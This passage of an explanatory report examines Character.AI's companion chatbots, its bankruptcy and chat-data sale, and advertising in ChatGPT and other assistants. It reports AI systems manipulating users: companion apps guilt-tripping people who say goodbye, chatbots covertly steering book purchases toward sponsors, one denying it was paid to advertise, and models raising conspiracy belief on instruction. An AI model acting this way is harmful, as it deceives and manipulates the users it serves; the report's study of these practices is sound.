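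Developers can change this. When the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, it raised belief in the conspiracy by less than 5 points when arguing for it, but still lowered belief by 11 points when arguing against it. GPT-5.2 usually argued against the conspiracy even when told to argue for it, whereas Claude Opus 4.6 nearly always complied and raised belief by 23 points. Corrections afterwards brought belief below its starting level.

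User approval would not push developers towards the safer design. In the experiments with both ordinary GPT-4o and the version without safeguards, participants rated the chatbot that promoted the conspiracy as more collaborative, and its arguments as stronger, than the one that told them the truth. They had not chosen which side the chatbot would take. In the Claude conversations that risked distorting beliefs, most users were looking for confirmation and few tested what Claude told them. To help them, Claude would have had to disagree without being asked, and some would probably have given it a thumbs-down.

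## Character.AI: companionship as a product

Unlike Anthropic, which sells mostly to businesses, Character Technologies depended on individual users growing attached enough to its chatbots to keep coming back. Its product, Character.AI, offers chatbots with names, personalities and memories. More than twenty million people used it each month, but the company went bankrupt in October 2026.

Companion AI relieves loneliness briefly, but experiments lasting several weeks have found little lasting benefit and little clear harm for adults. The most serious allegations concern children. Lawsuits over those allegations scared away investors who might have rescued the company, though it would have lost money even without the lawsuits.

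### A billion-dollar company that lost its founders

As early as 1966, people confided in ELIZA, a simple program that turned their sentences into questions. Companionship first became a large business in China, where Microsoft launched the chatbot Xiaoice in 2014. Two former Google researchers founded Character Technologies in 2021 and opened Character.AI to the public the next year. Users could invent a character, such as a pirate, a therapist or a boyfriend, and publish it for others to talk to. *Explaining companion chatbot* (Rijo, 2026) counts more than eighteen million of these characters. The basic service is free, and a subscription costs $9.99 a month.

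In 2023 investors put $150 million into Character Technologies at a valuation of $1 billion. In August 2024 Google paid about $2.7 billion to license the company's technology and hired back the founders. The company kept the app and its users but lost the people who had designed its models, and it later switched to adapting models that other companies had released.

Use stayed high. *Character.AI破产启示录* (Yang, 2026), an article on the Chinese technology site DoNews, puts average use at 75 minutes a day and the number of subscribers at about 139,000, or 0.7 per cent of monthly users. Its estimate of the company's costs is far above what court filings suggest, but the subscriber figure is believable because, at $9.99 each, those subscribers would pay about $1.4 million a month, which is within the range the company reported.

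### How a companion holds users

A companion is an ordinary language model with a written personality, stored notes about the user and features that make it seem human. Suppose Dana tells a character named Leo on Monday that she is dreading dinner with her sister. The software saves a note. When she opens the app on Thursday, the software gives the model Leo's description, the note and her recent messages, and the model writes Leo's next message, asking how the dinner went. Dana is pleased to feel remembered and tells Leo more.

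Psychologists call this sharing of private matters self-disclosure, and it brings people closer because each confidence encourages another. It also makes switching to a rival app harder, because the new app would have no record of Dana's sister, and the longer Dana talks to Leo, the more she would give up.

Character.AI also had features that made its characters seem human. According to court documents that Rijo describes, it showed a typing indicator, paused as if composing a reply, and used a voice that said "um" and "uh". These features don't improve the answers. But novelists and game designers also try to make invented people seem real, and many users come to Character.AI for the same sort of fun. Unlike a novel, a companion can reply to the user, including when the user tries to leave.

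### What happens when users say goodbye

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested how six popular companion apps respond when a user says goodbye. A language model posed as a user, chatted for a while and then said goodbye, 200 times per app. The researchers checked the replies for six tactics, including guilt ("You're leaving already?"), hints that the user would miss something, and role-played attempts to hold the user back.

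Five of the apps used such tactics in 37 per cent of farewells on average. The rates ranged from 13.5 per cent for Chai to 59 per cent for PolyBuzz, with Character.AI at 26.5 per cent. The sixth app, a wellness service called Flourish, never used them, so a companion app can evidently operate without them. The audit does not show whether anyone designed these replies. A model trained on romantic fiction might produce such replies without being instructed to.

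The researchers then ran experiments with about 3,300 American adults. In the main design, people chatted with a companion for about fifteen minutes, said goodbye, and received a randomly assigned neutral or manipulative reply. Manipulative replies increased activity after the goodbye by up to 14 times, though that multiple makes the effect sound larger than it is, because people normally do almost nothing after saying goodbye. People stayed because they were curious about what the chatbot had been about to tell them or angry enough to object to its tone, not because they enjoyed the conversation.

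This is close to a pure case of engagement that users do not value. Unlike the extra scrolling in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, it comes from a message aimed at a person who has just decided to stop. Market pressure restrains the cruder versions, since needy or controlling replies made participants more likely to say they would abandon the app and criticize it to others. Hints that the user would miss something were effective at keeping people in the conversation and annoyed them less, so a company that tested both would probably keep the hints. However, the participants had no history with the chatbot, and someone who had talked to Leo for a year might react quite differently.

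### Short-term relief from loneliness

Companion AI makes people feel less lonely for a while. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2025), De Freitas and colleagues randomly assigned people to a short session with an AI companion, a chat with a human stranger, YouTube videos or nothing. The companion reduced loneliness about as much as the stranger did and more than the videos. In a further study, the relief recurred each day for a week. Feeling heard seemed to explain much of the relief.

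Some users describe much larger benefits. *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots* (Maples, Cerit and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 1,006 students who used a companion called Replika. Thirty said it had stopped them from thinking about suicide. The survey had no comparison group and was less likely to reach students whom Replika had failed, but it would be wrong to dismiss these reports.

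Experiments lasting several weeks have been less encouraging. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) assigned 183 people to either use a companion chatbot or play word games for ten minutes a day over three weeks. Social health and relationships did not differ significantly between the two groups. A study this size could easily miss a modest effect in either direction, but unlike most research on companions, it included a comparison group that used no chatbot.

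*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger trial by researchers at OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. For four weeks, 981 people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and also to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic. Because everyone used a chatbot, the trial cannot show whether people would have been better off without one.

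The differences between the groups were small. People who used voice were somewhat less lonely and dependent than people who typed, but the advantage shrank among heavy users. People who had to discuss personal matters ended up slightly lonelier than those who could choose their topics, but less emotionally dependent on the chatbot, contrary to the intuition that intimate talk makes people dependent.

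The trial's most quoted finding is that people who used ChatGPT more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. This is a correlation, because the researchers randomized the voice and the topic but let participants decide how long to talk. A man whose marriage is ending may talk to a chatbot for two hours a night because he is lonely, and the data would look the same if the chatbot were making him lonelier.

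### Wanting a companion more and enjoying it less

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues (2025) came closer to isolating the effect of attachment. They adjusted a language model's internal activity to vary how strongly it sought a relationship with the user, and randomly assigned people to different strengths. The experiments had 3,532 participants, some of whom used the models for four weeks.

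Relationship-seeking models were more appealing at first, but their appeal declined over the month, while signs of attachment grew and people became more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. Addiction researchers describe a similar pattern, in which people keep wanting something even as they like it less. The month of use brought no detectable benefit to psychological or social health. Moderately relationship-seeking models produced more attachment than extreme ones, so a company that wanted loyal customers would not need a chatbot that openly pressures them to stay.

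This is probably the best evidence that companion AI can create some of the demand it satisfies. It supports the commercial objection more strongly than the loneliness studies do, because the researchers changed the design and people's wants changed with it. But attachment to a chatbot is a narrow change in values. The experiment provides no evidence that participants became less able to examine their moral or political views, and because it lasted only a month, it is weak evidence about people who keep a companion for years.

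### Users who confide the most

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues studied people who had chosen to use Character.AI, and *Nature Human Behaviour* published their research in August 2026. An early version, *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), describes a survey of 1,131 users, 244 of whom also donated chats containing more than 400,000 messages. Only about 12 per cent gave companionship as their main reason for using the service, but about half described a chatbot as a friend, companion or romantic partner. Many users seem to have started using the service for entertainment and continued because they valued the company.

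People who used the chatbots for companionship reported lower well-being. The association was stronger among those who used them intensively, disclosed more about themselves or had little support from other people. Confiding in friends generally goes along with feeling better, so the result suggests that confiding in software may not work the same way. For example, a chatbot can't visit a user who says she has stopped eating, as a friend could.

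The study cannot establish that confiding in a chatbot caused the harm. Zhang and colleagues compared different people with one another, and found that those with smaller social networks were more likely to seek companionship from a chatbot in the first place. Unhappy people also have more to confide. Given this study and the experiments, the most likely explanation is that lonely people seek out chatbot companions, get brief relief and mostly stay lonely, while some become attached. It is still unknown whether the chatbot replaces friends they would otherwise have made, and this is the most important question in judging the product.

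### Children, lawsuits and the end of open-ended chat

The experiments all recruited adults, but many of Character.AI's users were children. Common Sense Media, an American non-profit, surveyed 1,060 teenagers for *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025) and found that 72 per cent had tried an AI companion. About a third had discussed something serious with one instead of with a person.

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in 2024. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that his death followed a breakdown closely tied to a romantic and sexual relationship with a character on the site. His mother sued that October, and other families followed. State governments later made broader accusations. *Attorney General Ellison asks court to protect children and consumers* (Minnesota Attorney General, 2026) alleges that chatbots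 posed as licensed professionals, exposed young users to sexual and violent conduct, and encouraged them to use drugs and hide things from their parents.

In November 2025 the company stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters. Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* reports that the company called these "extraordinary steps" and more conservative than those of many of its peers. In January 2026 the company settled several of the families' cases. Kentucky sued it the same month, and Pennsylvania sued in May over a character that had presented itself as a licensed psychiatrist.

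Because the cases were settled, no jury decided whether a chatbot had caused a child's death, whereas a jury did decide that Instagram had harmed K.G.M. The lawsuits still changed the product before any verdict, which counts in favour of a society with independent courts, but the changes came too late for the children concerned. The company had let minors use the service freely for about three years, and the new rule's effectiveness depended on how well the company could identify them.

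### What companion chatbot laws require

California passed its companion chatbot law, Senate Bill 243, in October 2025. It covers systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations, and leaves out customer service bots and most characters in video games. As signed, it requires companies to:

- tell users that they are talking to an AI, if a reasonable person might think otherwise;
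- have a published procedure for dealing with talk of suicide or self-harm, including referral to crisis services;
- remind users whom they know to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break and that the chatbot is not human;
- take reasonable measures to keep the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images for those minors or urging them into sexual conduct;
- report each year, from July 2027, on crisis referrals and their procedures for handling suicidal thoughts.

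People harmed by a violation can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. A New York law in force since November 2025 also requires a procedure for responding to suicide risk and regular reminders, for adults as well as minors, that the chatbot is not human.

Neither law does much about attachment in adults. An early draft of the California bill would have required companies to take reasonable steps to prevent their chatbots from rewarding users at unpredictable intervals or encouraging more use, but legislators removed that provision. A company can obey the final law and still design characters that act hurt when an adult says goodnight. The reminders may also achieve little, since most users already know that the characters are software. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments on flattery, telling people that advice came from an AI did not reduce its effect on their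 judgement.

### Why the company failed

On 12 October 2026, Character Technologies filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which lets a company keep operating while it sells or reorganizes its business. It told the court that it could not generate enough cash because of high costs, "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement". Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) cites figures from the chief executive's declaration, which 404 Media had obtained.

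Computing cost the company $13.8 million a month in 2024 and $10 million a month in 2025. From January to August 2026 it spent $56.1 million on computing, or about $7 million a month, and $19.7 million on staff, or about $2.5 million a month. Revenue from all sources never exceeded $5.3 million a month. So even in its best month:

Computing + staff − revenue = 7.0 + 2.5 − 5.3 = $4.2 million lost

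That figure excludes rent, marketing and legal fees. In August the company was actually losing $8 million to $9 million a month. Legal bills may have been a large part of the difference, but the company would have needed new money even without them. Koebler (2026) reports in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* that the company acknowledged this.

The figures are also evidence against the idea that firms always profit when people use AI products more. With about twenty million users, Character.AI spent roughly 35 cents per user each month on computing and took in at most 27 cents. It had tried to close the gap by adding advertisements in mid-2025, and Rijo's *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales* (2026) describes advertising revenue rising fivefold in 13 months. With advertisements, each extra hour of chat brought in some revenue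 as well as adding to computing costs. If computing continues to get cheaper, long conversations could become profitable, and firms would then have a much stronger incentive to prolong them than Character.AI had.

On the other reading, markets and courts punished a harmful product. A banker's declaration supports this view. Rijo's *Character.ai drew one unusable offer from 28 potential buyers* (2026) reports that an investment bank approached some 28 possible buyers or investors over about a year. They said they were impressed by the product but that "the litigation and regulatory overhang on Character was too great". The bank got one offer, which the company could not use. But the company had some incentive to blame regulators rather than its own business, and investors may have cited the lawsuits because it was more polite than saying the app would never make money.

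High costs and lawsuits are probably both needed to explain Character.AI's failure. Many AI companies lose money and survive because investors keep funding them, but the lawsuits made investors unwilling to fund this one. The courts awarded no damages, but the cases made the company's future liabilities impossible to estimate. This is a real but weak form of correction, because it works best against companies that are short of cash. Meta is still in business after losing two jury trials and agreeing to pay $17 billion.

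### Where the demand went

Character.AI collapsed even though spending on companion apps was growing. PYMNTS's *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (2026) puts the apps' mobile revenue at $150 million in the first quarter of 2026, more than twelve times the figure three years earlier. Much of that growth is in romance. According to Rijo, 214 romantic and adult apps took in $162.8 million in the first half of 2026.

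Large firms sell companionship too. Elon Musk's xAI added animated characters to its Grok chatbot in July 2025, including a flirtatious one called Ani, and Meta has let people create and talk to AI characters in its apps since 2024. In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission began questioning companies about companion chatbots, including xAI, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and Google's parent company. OpenAI sells ChatGPT as an assistant, but the campaign to keep GPT-4o showed that some people use it as a confidant.

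It is less certain that Character.AI's users moved to these firms. The company still had more than twenty million users in the months before it failed, and the revenue figures suggest that small specialist apps are doing well. Still, large firms have a long-run advantage because they can fund companions from other income and afford the lawsuits. If they take over the companion business, a large firm could run a companion at a loss to keep people on its other services, and the companion's costs and legal bills would be unlikely to shut it down.

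### The auction and the users' chats

Reports of the sale give several prices because they describe different things.

| Amount | What it paid for |
|---|---|
| $10 million | The opening cash bid for the app and business, from a company called Smirks and Pangs Acquisition |
| $24.7 million | The cash part of the same bidder's winning offer |
| Over $32 million | The winning offer including non-cash items |
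| $20 million | Disney's separate licence to some of the technology, without the app or the chats |

The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) gives the cash figure, and the company's 2 December announcement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), gives the larger one. The two deals together are worth a little over $52 million, about a twentieth of the 2023 valuation. Neither deal is final, and the bankruptcy court in Delaware is due to consider them on 7 and 8 December.

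The court dispute is mainly about what users told their companions. The archive covers more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million registered to minors. According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users' Private Chats* (2026), it includes conversations about self-harm, eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, some with characters posing as therapists. Each chat is linked to a profile, an internet address and, for users the company had flagged, a risk score.

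In October the attorneys general of 39 states and the District of Columbia set nine conditions for any buyer. These included effective age checks, no characters posing as therapists, doctors or lawyers, no training of models on chats beyond what users had agreed to, and an account-wide opt-out from targeted advertising (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai faces 40 attorneys general over who can buy its users' chats*). The opening bid's terms put no such limits on the buyer (Hong, 2026, *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*). In November 42 attorneys general asked the court to reject those terms and to exclude children's chats and other sensitive data from any sale.

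They appear to have won part of this. The company now says that the buyer will not receive accounts or data from users under 18. It also says that it is selling a working service and transferring adults' chats so that people can keep talking to their characters, which many of them surely want. But a 15-year-old who signed up as 20 is still recorded as an adult, and about 19 million accounts would go to the buyer. The company had told these users in its privacy policy that it did not sell personal information for money.

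The company says the buyer will maintain its safety and privacy standards, but the court has not decided whether to make that promise binding. According to Rijo's *Character.ai users' chats face a $10m sale to Smirks and Pangs* (2026), the opening bid also covered the company's accounts with advertising networks, so the new owner could acquire both a record of what users confided and an existing way to sell their attention to advertisers.

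## Advertising in ChatGPT and other assistants

OpenAI sells advertising beside conversations in ChatGPT, which more than a billion people use each week, and Character.AI's buyer may one day sell advertising based on users' chats. As far as outsiders can tell, the advertisements have not changed ChatGPT's answers. But in experiments, a chatbot that argued for a sponsor's product sold far more of it than one that only listed the product first, and most customers did not notice it was doing so. Companies therefore have a commercial reason to let sponsors influence their assistants' answers.

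### What OpenAI launched in 2026

OpenAI began showing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026. Only logged-in adults see them, on either the free plan or Go, which costs $8 a month. According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), someone researching recipes might see an advertisement for a meal kit. Advertisements appear below the answer with a "sponsored" label, and the company keeps them away from conversations about health, mental health or politics. Free users can turn off advertisements if they accept fewer messages a day.

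ChatGPT's advertising system runs separately from the one that writes its answers. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) reports that the advertising system turns the conversation into search queries to find possible advertisements, while a language model reads the chat and suggests others. Unless users turn off personalization, the system can also use their past chats.

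An auction then decides which advertisement appears. OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, a help page for advertisers, calls it a "relevance-weighted, second-price auction" and suggests a starting bid of $3 to $5 per click. OpenAI does not give the formula, but auctions of this kind usually work as follows:

Score = bid × relevance

Price per click = runner-up's score ÷ winner's relevance

Suppose a meal-kit company bids $5 with a relevance of 0.5, and a grocer bids $3 with a relevance of 0.9. Multiplying bid by relevance gives the grocer 2.7 and the meal-kit company 2.5, so the grocer wins and pays 2.5 ÷ 0.9, or about $2.78, for each click. This gives users some protection against irrelevant advertisements, because a high bid alone does not win the space.

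OpenAI's main promises, made before the launch in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), are that advertisements will not influence answers, advertisers will not see conversations, and the company will not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT. In March, OpenAI said the advertisements had not affected its measures of consumer trust, but it published no figures. The separate systems make the promise about answers more believable, though outsiders cannot check how OpenAI trains the model that writes them.

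ChatGPT's advertising business has grown quickly. In October, The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* put the number of advertisers above 100,000, up from 20,000 in late August. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) reports that annualized ad sales rose from $2 billion before the holiday season to $3 billion after Cyber Monday (30 November). The higher figure assumes that sales continue all year at the rate of an unusually good period. OpenAI expects total revenue of about $35 billion in 2026, so advertising is still a small part of its income.

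### What Google, Meta and Anthropic do

Google and Microsoft started from existing advertising businesses. *LLM Ads Explained* (2026), a guide for marketers, says that both companies draw ads for their AI products from campaigns that advertisers already run. Google's ads appear in AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, and in AI Mode, its conversational search. In January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who then led Google DeepMind, said there were no plans for advertising in Gemini, Google's separate chatbot.

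Since December 2025, Meta has used what people say to its assistant, Meta AI, to decide what they see on Facebook and Instagram, including advertisements. Someone who asks the assistant about hiking trails may later see advertisements for boots in their feed. Meta says it excludes subjects such as religion, health and politics, but it announced no way to opt out except not using the assistant. This arrangement can give Meta a reason to encourage people to confide in the assistant, even if it doesn't change the assistant's answers.

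Anthropic explains why it keeps advertising out of Claude with the example of a user who mentions trouble sleeping. An assistant without advertisers would explore possible causes, such as stress or a noisy bedroom, whereas one that depends on advertising also has a reason to look for something to sell. Anthropic also argues that developers don't yet understand well how the goals they set shape a model's behaviour, so an advertising goal could have unpredictable effects. OpenAI's experience with thumbs-up ratings makes that worry reasonable. However, Anthropic's customers are mostly corporate, so it gives up less by refusing ads than OpenAI would.

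### Free access and Zoë Hitzig's objection

OpenAI defends advertising as a way to fund access for people who cannot or will not pay. When Anthropic mocked chatbot advertising in its Super Bowl commercials, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the company dishonest and said it sold an expensive product to "rich people". He also said that "access creates agency", and AIChief quotes his claim that more people use ChatGPT for free in Texas than use Claude in the whole United States.

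A student who gets free help with algebra gains some ability to reason for herself, and an advertisement for notebooks under the answer takes little of that away. Most people would probably choose advertisements over a weaker free model or no free model at all.

Zoë Hitzig, an economist who had spent two years as a researcher at OpenAI, resigned on the day the test began and explained why in The New York Times. Hitzig does not think advertising is wrong in itself, and she expected the first advertisements to follow OpenAI's principles. But she feared that later ones would not, because advertising would give the company strong incentives to override its own rules. She compared OpenAI with Facebook, which once promised its users control over their data and a vote on policy changes, and later retreated from both. She thinks the stakes are higher with a chatbot because people have told ChatGPT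 about their illnesses, their marriages and their belief in God.

Hitzig and Altman disagree less than it seems. Free access justifies some advertising, but Hitzig objects to letting the company that profits from it set the limits. She suggested other ways to fund free use, such as a surcharge on businesses that replace workers with AI. She also suggested independent oversight with real power over how companies use conversations. As far as outsiders can see, OpenAI has kept its promises for ten months, but that is too short a time to refute a prediction about incentives.

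Subscriptions also reward companies for making users dependent, and people who cannot afford the fee get less. Advertising keeps the product cheap, but it means the company earns more from some conversations than others. A chat about mattresses can earn several dollars from one click, while a long chat about grief should earn nothing under OpenAI's rules. Companies may therefore be more tempted to steer people towards shopping than to keep them talking, which is a different danger from that of a social media feed.

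### Three ways to include a sponsor

Suppose Nadia asks an assistant to recommend a vacuum cleaner for a small flat and a long-haired dog, for $200 or less. The best choice for her is the Tern, but the maker of a rival model, the Corvo, is willing to pay to advertise it. The company that runs the assistant could use that money in three ways.

| Design | What Nadia reads | How the sponsor gets in |
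|---|---|---|
| Labelled advertisement beside the answer | The answer recommends the Tern. A box below it, labelled "Sponsored", shows the Corvo. | An auction fills the box, and the answer stays the same. |
| Sponsored suggestion inside the answer | "The Tern copes well with long hair. The Corvo is also worth a look, and it's very quiet." | Hidden instructions tell the model to mention the Corvo in this conversation. |
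| Model trained to favour a sponsor | "The Corvo suits a small flat. The Tern is powerful, but some owners find it heavy." | Training has made the model more likely to recommend the Corvo to everyone. |

Nadia can ignore the box more easily than a sponsored suggestion. An investigator with access to the company's records could find the instruction behind that suggestion. If the sponsor's influence came from training instead, there would be no such instruction, and the investigator would have to ask the model many similar questions and look for a pattern. The influence would also be hard to label, because it might lie in the faint criticism of the Tern.

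Engineers can already put sponsored content inside an assistant's answers. *LLMAdBench* (2026), which tests how people react to such advertising, describes a tool called PILA that adds sponsored content by rewriting a finished answer, without changing the underlying model. *LLM Advertisement based on Neuron Auctions* (2026) proposes finding a model's "brand-specific neurons", the units whose activity makes it more or less likely to recommend a brand, and auctioning influence over them. Advertisers would pay more for influence that makes answers worse, but they would still be buying influence over the model's recommendations, which is close to training a preference into it.

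### Whether people notice advertisements in the answers

In *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of sponsored suggestions. They built a copy of ChatGPT that guessed each user's interests and personality from the conversation and worked a matching product into its replies. The 179 participants, who thought they were assessing the chatbot's personality, used it for tasks such as planning meals and writing cover letters. Some saw no advertisements, some saw unlabelled ones, and some saw advertisements labelled with a small "Sponsored" link in the corner of the reply.

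Between two-thirds and seven-eighths of participants shown ads noticed products or brands in the chatbot's replies, but many did not realize these were ads. One participant assumed the chatbot had mentioned the online course companies Coursera and LinkedIn because they were popular and trustworthy. Others mistook the ad links for references. About half of the participants who received replies with the "Sponsored" link did not notice it, and hardly anyone clicked on it.

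When the chatbot used GPT-4o, people rated it as more credible and helpful with unlabelled advertisements than without any. With about 30 people in each group, that difference could easily be chance, but the ratings show no sign that hidden advertising put people off. When the researchers later asked about advertising directly, however, many people called it manipulative or intrusive. Some had already told the chatbot to stop advertising, which suggests that an assistant should let users control advertising within the conversation. One person asked the chatbot whether it was being paid to advertise, and the chatbot said no.

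The researchers inserted advertisements whenever a product was even remotely relevant, far more often than a careful company would. One cover letter for a teaching job praised the design service Canva. Rarer advertisements would annoy people less but would also be harder to spot.

### Chatbots that sell books

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports a larger experiment in which 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books each picked one from a catalogue of 5,495. Some used an ordinary search page, and others talked to a chatbot running on one of five leading models. The software marked a random fifth of the books it found as sponsored, so someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book about 20 per cent of the time.

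The table shows how often people chose a sponsored book and how well they detected the promotion. The detection score is the average share of correct answers when people named the books they thought the system had favoured. People who noticed no favouritism scored zero.

| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
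| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first but described all books neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade people to choose sponsored books | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade people and hide the fact | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Talking to a chatbot had little effect on how often people chose sponsored books unless the researchers had told it to sell them. It then praised the sponsored books, tied them to what the reader had said, described the other books briefly and flatly, and added caveats about them. The last two habits, which made the alternatives look worse, were most strongly associated with choosing a sponsored book. The chatbot rarely made things up, so a fact-checker would have found little to correct in most of these conversations, even though the advice overall was badly slanted.

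The labels had less effect than regulators might hope. The share of people who chose a promoted book fell from 61.2 to 55.5 per cent, which could be due to chance, although the data are also compatible with a fall of about 12 percentage points. Salvi and colleagues recruited the people who saw labels a few weeks after the people who did not, so this comparison is less reliable than the others. Most people who knew that the chatbot was promoting certain books still chose one.

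How much these choices mattered to participants is less clear. They could swap their book for one dollar, and more than 60 per cent in every group did so, although books in the catalogue cost $7.40 on average, so most evidently did not care much which book they had picked. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by about 5 percentage points in the groups that had faced persuasion, and hardly at all among people who had used the search page. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbots had created genuine conviction, since most people who had kept their book still wanted it. The result could also mean that few people had much to regret, because the sponsored books were chosen at random from titles that matched the reader's request and were probably about as good as the rest. Real advertisers, by contrast, often gain most from promoting a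 product that customers would not otherwise choose.

Within the limits of the experiment, all five models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, were equally good at selling. Anthropic keeps advertisements out of the Claude app, but a shop can still build a sales assistant on Claude and tell it what to promote.

Shoppers may be able to counter sponsored bias by asking the assistant for a table. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated four earlier experiments on sponsored recommendations with twelve models, and found that the models stopped favouring the sponsor when the user added such a request, which took about thirty tokens (roughly twenty words). A table makes it harder to praise one product at length and barely describe another. It does not protect users from sponsored products that are themselves harmful, and only people who suspect a bias will think of asking for one. In the book experiment,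 only 22 per cent of the people who talked to the openly persuasive chatbot without labels reported any bias. A model trained to favour a sponsor's product might also fill in the table in that product's favour.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

No published trial has tested a shopping assistant that its developer trained to favour a sponsor. The nearest evidence comes from politics. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) studied which features of a chatbot do most to change people's minds. They had 19 models discuss 707 political issues with 76,977 people, then checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims the models made.

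Post-training, meaning further training after a model has learned to predict text, raised persuasiveness by as much as 51 per cent, and instructions to the model raised it by as much as 27 per cent. These are relative gains, so if an ordinary conversation moved opinion by 10 points, one with the best instructions would move it by up to 12.7. Larger models and personalization, which many people expect to matter most, helped somewhat, but personalization added less than one percentage point to the change in people's opinions.

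The most effective instruction told the model to supply plenty of facts and evidence. The successful post-training method used a second model to predict which of several possible replies would be most persuasive, and sent that reply. Models that made more checkable claims in a conversation generally changed more minds. This is somewhat encouraging, because people seem to respond to reasons more than to flattery or psychological tricks. But the methods that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate, perhaps because a model that has to keep producing evidence runs out of good evidence and starts using bad evidence.

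In Susser and colleagues' terms, offering someone reasons is persuasion, which respects their autonomy, but weighing reasons serves no purpose if they are false. A user can hardly check twenty claims in the middle of a conversation. The training method doesn't depend on who uses it or why, so a furniture company could train a model to sell sofas, and a government could train one to defend its policies. Neither would need the largest models, since a small model that anyone can download persuaded people about as well as GPT-4o after this training.

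*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found that AI was more persuasive than ordinary online workers, winners of a persuasion tournament and elite debaters, including four world champions. The conversations were in text, where a machine can produce evidence much faster than a person can type.

Findings about political persuasion may not apply exactly to shopping. Personalization did little to change political opinions, but in the book experiment it was one of the techniques associated with successful selling. The difference makes sense, because a reader's taste is a good reason to recommend one novel over another, while a voter's hobbies don't affect whether a tax is fair.

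### Purchases and values

If the assistant persuades Nadia to buy the Corvo, she ends up with a worse vacuum cleaner, but her values don't change. Most advertising probably has no greater effect than this. The book experiment measured what people bought, and no study of advertising in assistants has yet measured whether it changes people's aims or principles.

Economists have argued for decades about whether advertising can shape what people want. In *The Affluent Society* (1958), John Kenneth Galbraith argued that producers create many of the wants they satisfy, so satisfying those wants does less good than it appears to. Friedrich Hayek replied in 1961 that people learn almost all their wants from others, including the wish to read great novels, and that a want can be important wherever it came from. Hayek's reply is a good one, so an argument that advertising threatens values must show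 more than that it creates wants. It must also show that advertising creates them in a way people would reject if they understood it, or that it leaves people less able to judge.

Advertising in assistants can influence what people want more directly than earlier advertising could, because people use assistants before they know what they want. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) tells advertisers that ChatGPT can help people "frame the decision, establish criteria, understand alternatives". Someone shopping for a vacuum cleaner might begin by caring about noise and finish by caring about suction, because the assistant kept returning to suction. That hardly matters for a vacuum cleaner, but it would matter a good deal if someone had paid to change the person's priorities when they were deciding whether to have cosmetic surgery, how to care for an ageing father or what kind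 of job to look for.

The danger to reflection comes from sponsors influencing the assistant's advice, and it grows as people rely on one assistant for more of their decisions. This is still an inference from experiments on books and politics. An advertisement in a box below the answer is unlikely to pose the same danger, because it resembles magazine advertising, which readers have long known how to discount.

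### What could move a company towards hidden influence

The obvious pressure on OpenAI is financial. At $3 billion a year, advertising brings in about $3 for each weekly user, while a Go subscription brings in $96. Meta earns more than $50 a year for each person who uses its apps daily, almost all of it from advertising. OpenAI can close some of that gap by selling more ad boxes, but advertisers will also want the ads to work. MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026) notes that, days before OpenAI announced its first billion, advertising agencies were complaining on LinkedIn that they saw no results. The difference between 27 and 61 per cent in the book experiment would give a company under that pressure a strong incentive to use the more effective method.

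OpenAI had explored weaving advertisements into answers, according to a December 2025 report in The Information that the marketing company Growl recounts on its blog. It launched a more cautious design instead, which counts in its favour. In August it told advertisers that it would explore "more native ways" for businesses to interact with consumers. Advertisers usually call an advertisement "native" when it resembles the content around it, but OpenAI repeated in the same announcement that advertisements would stay separate from answers.

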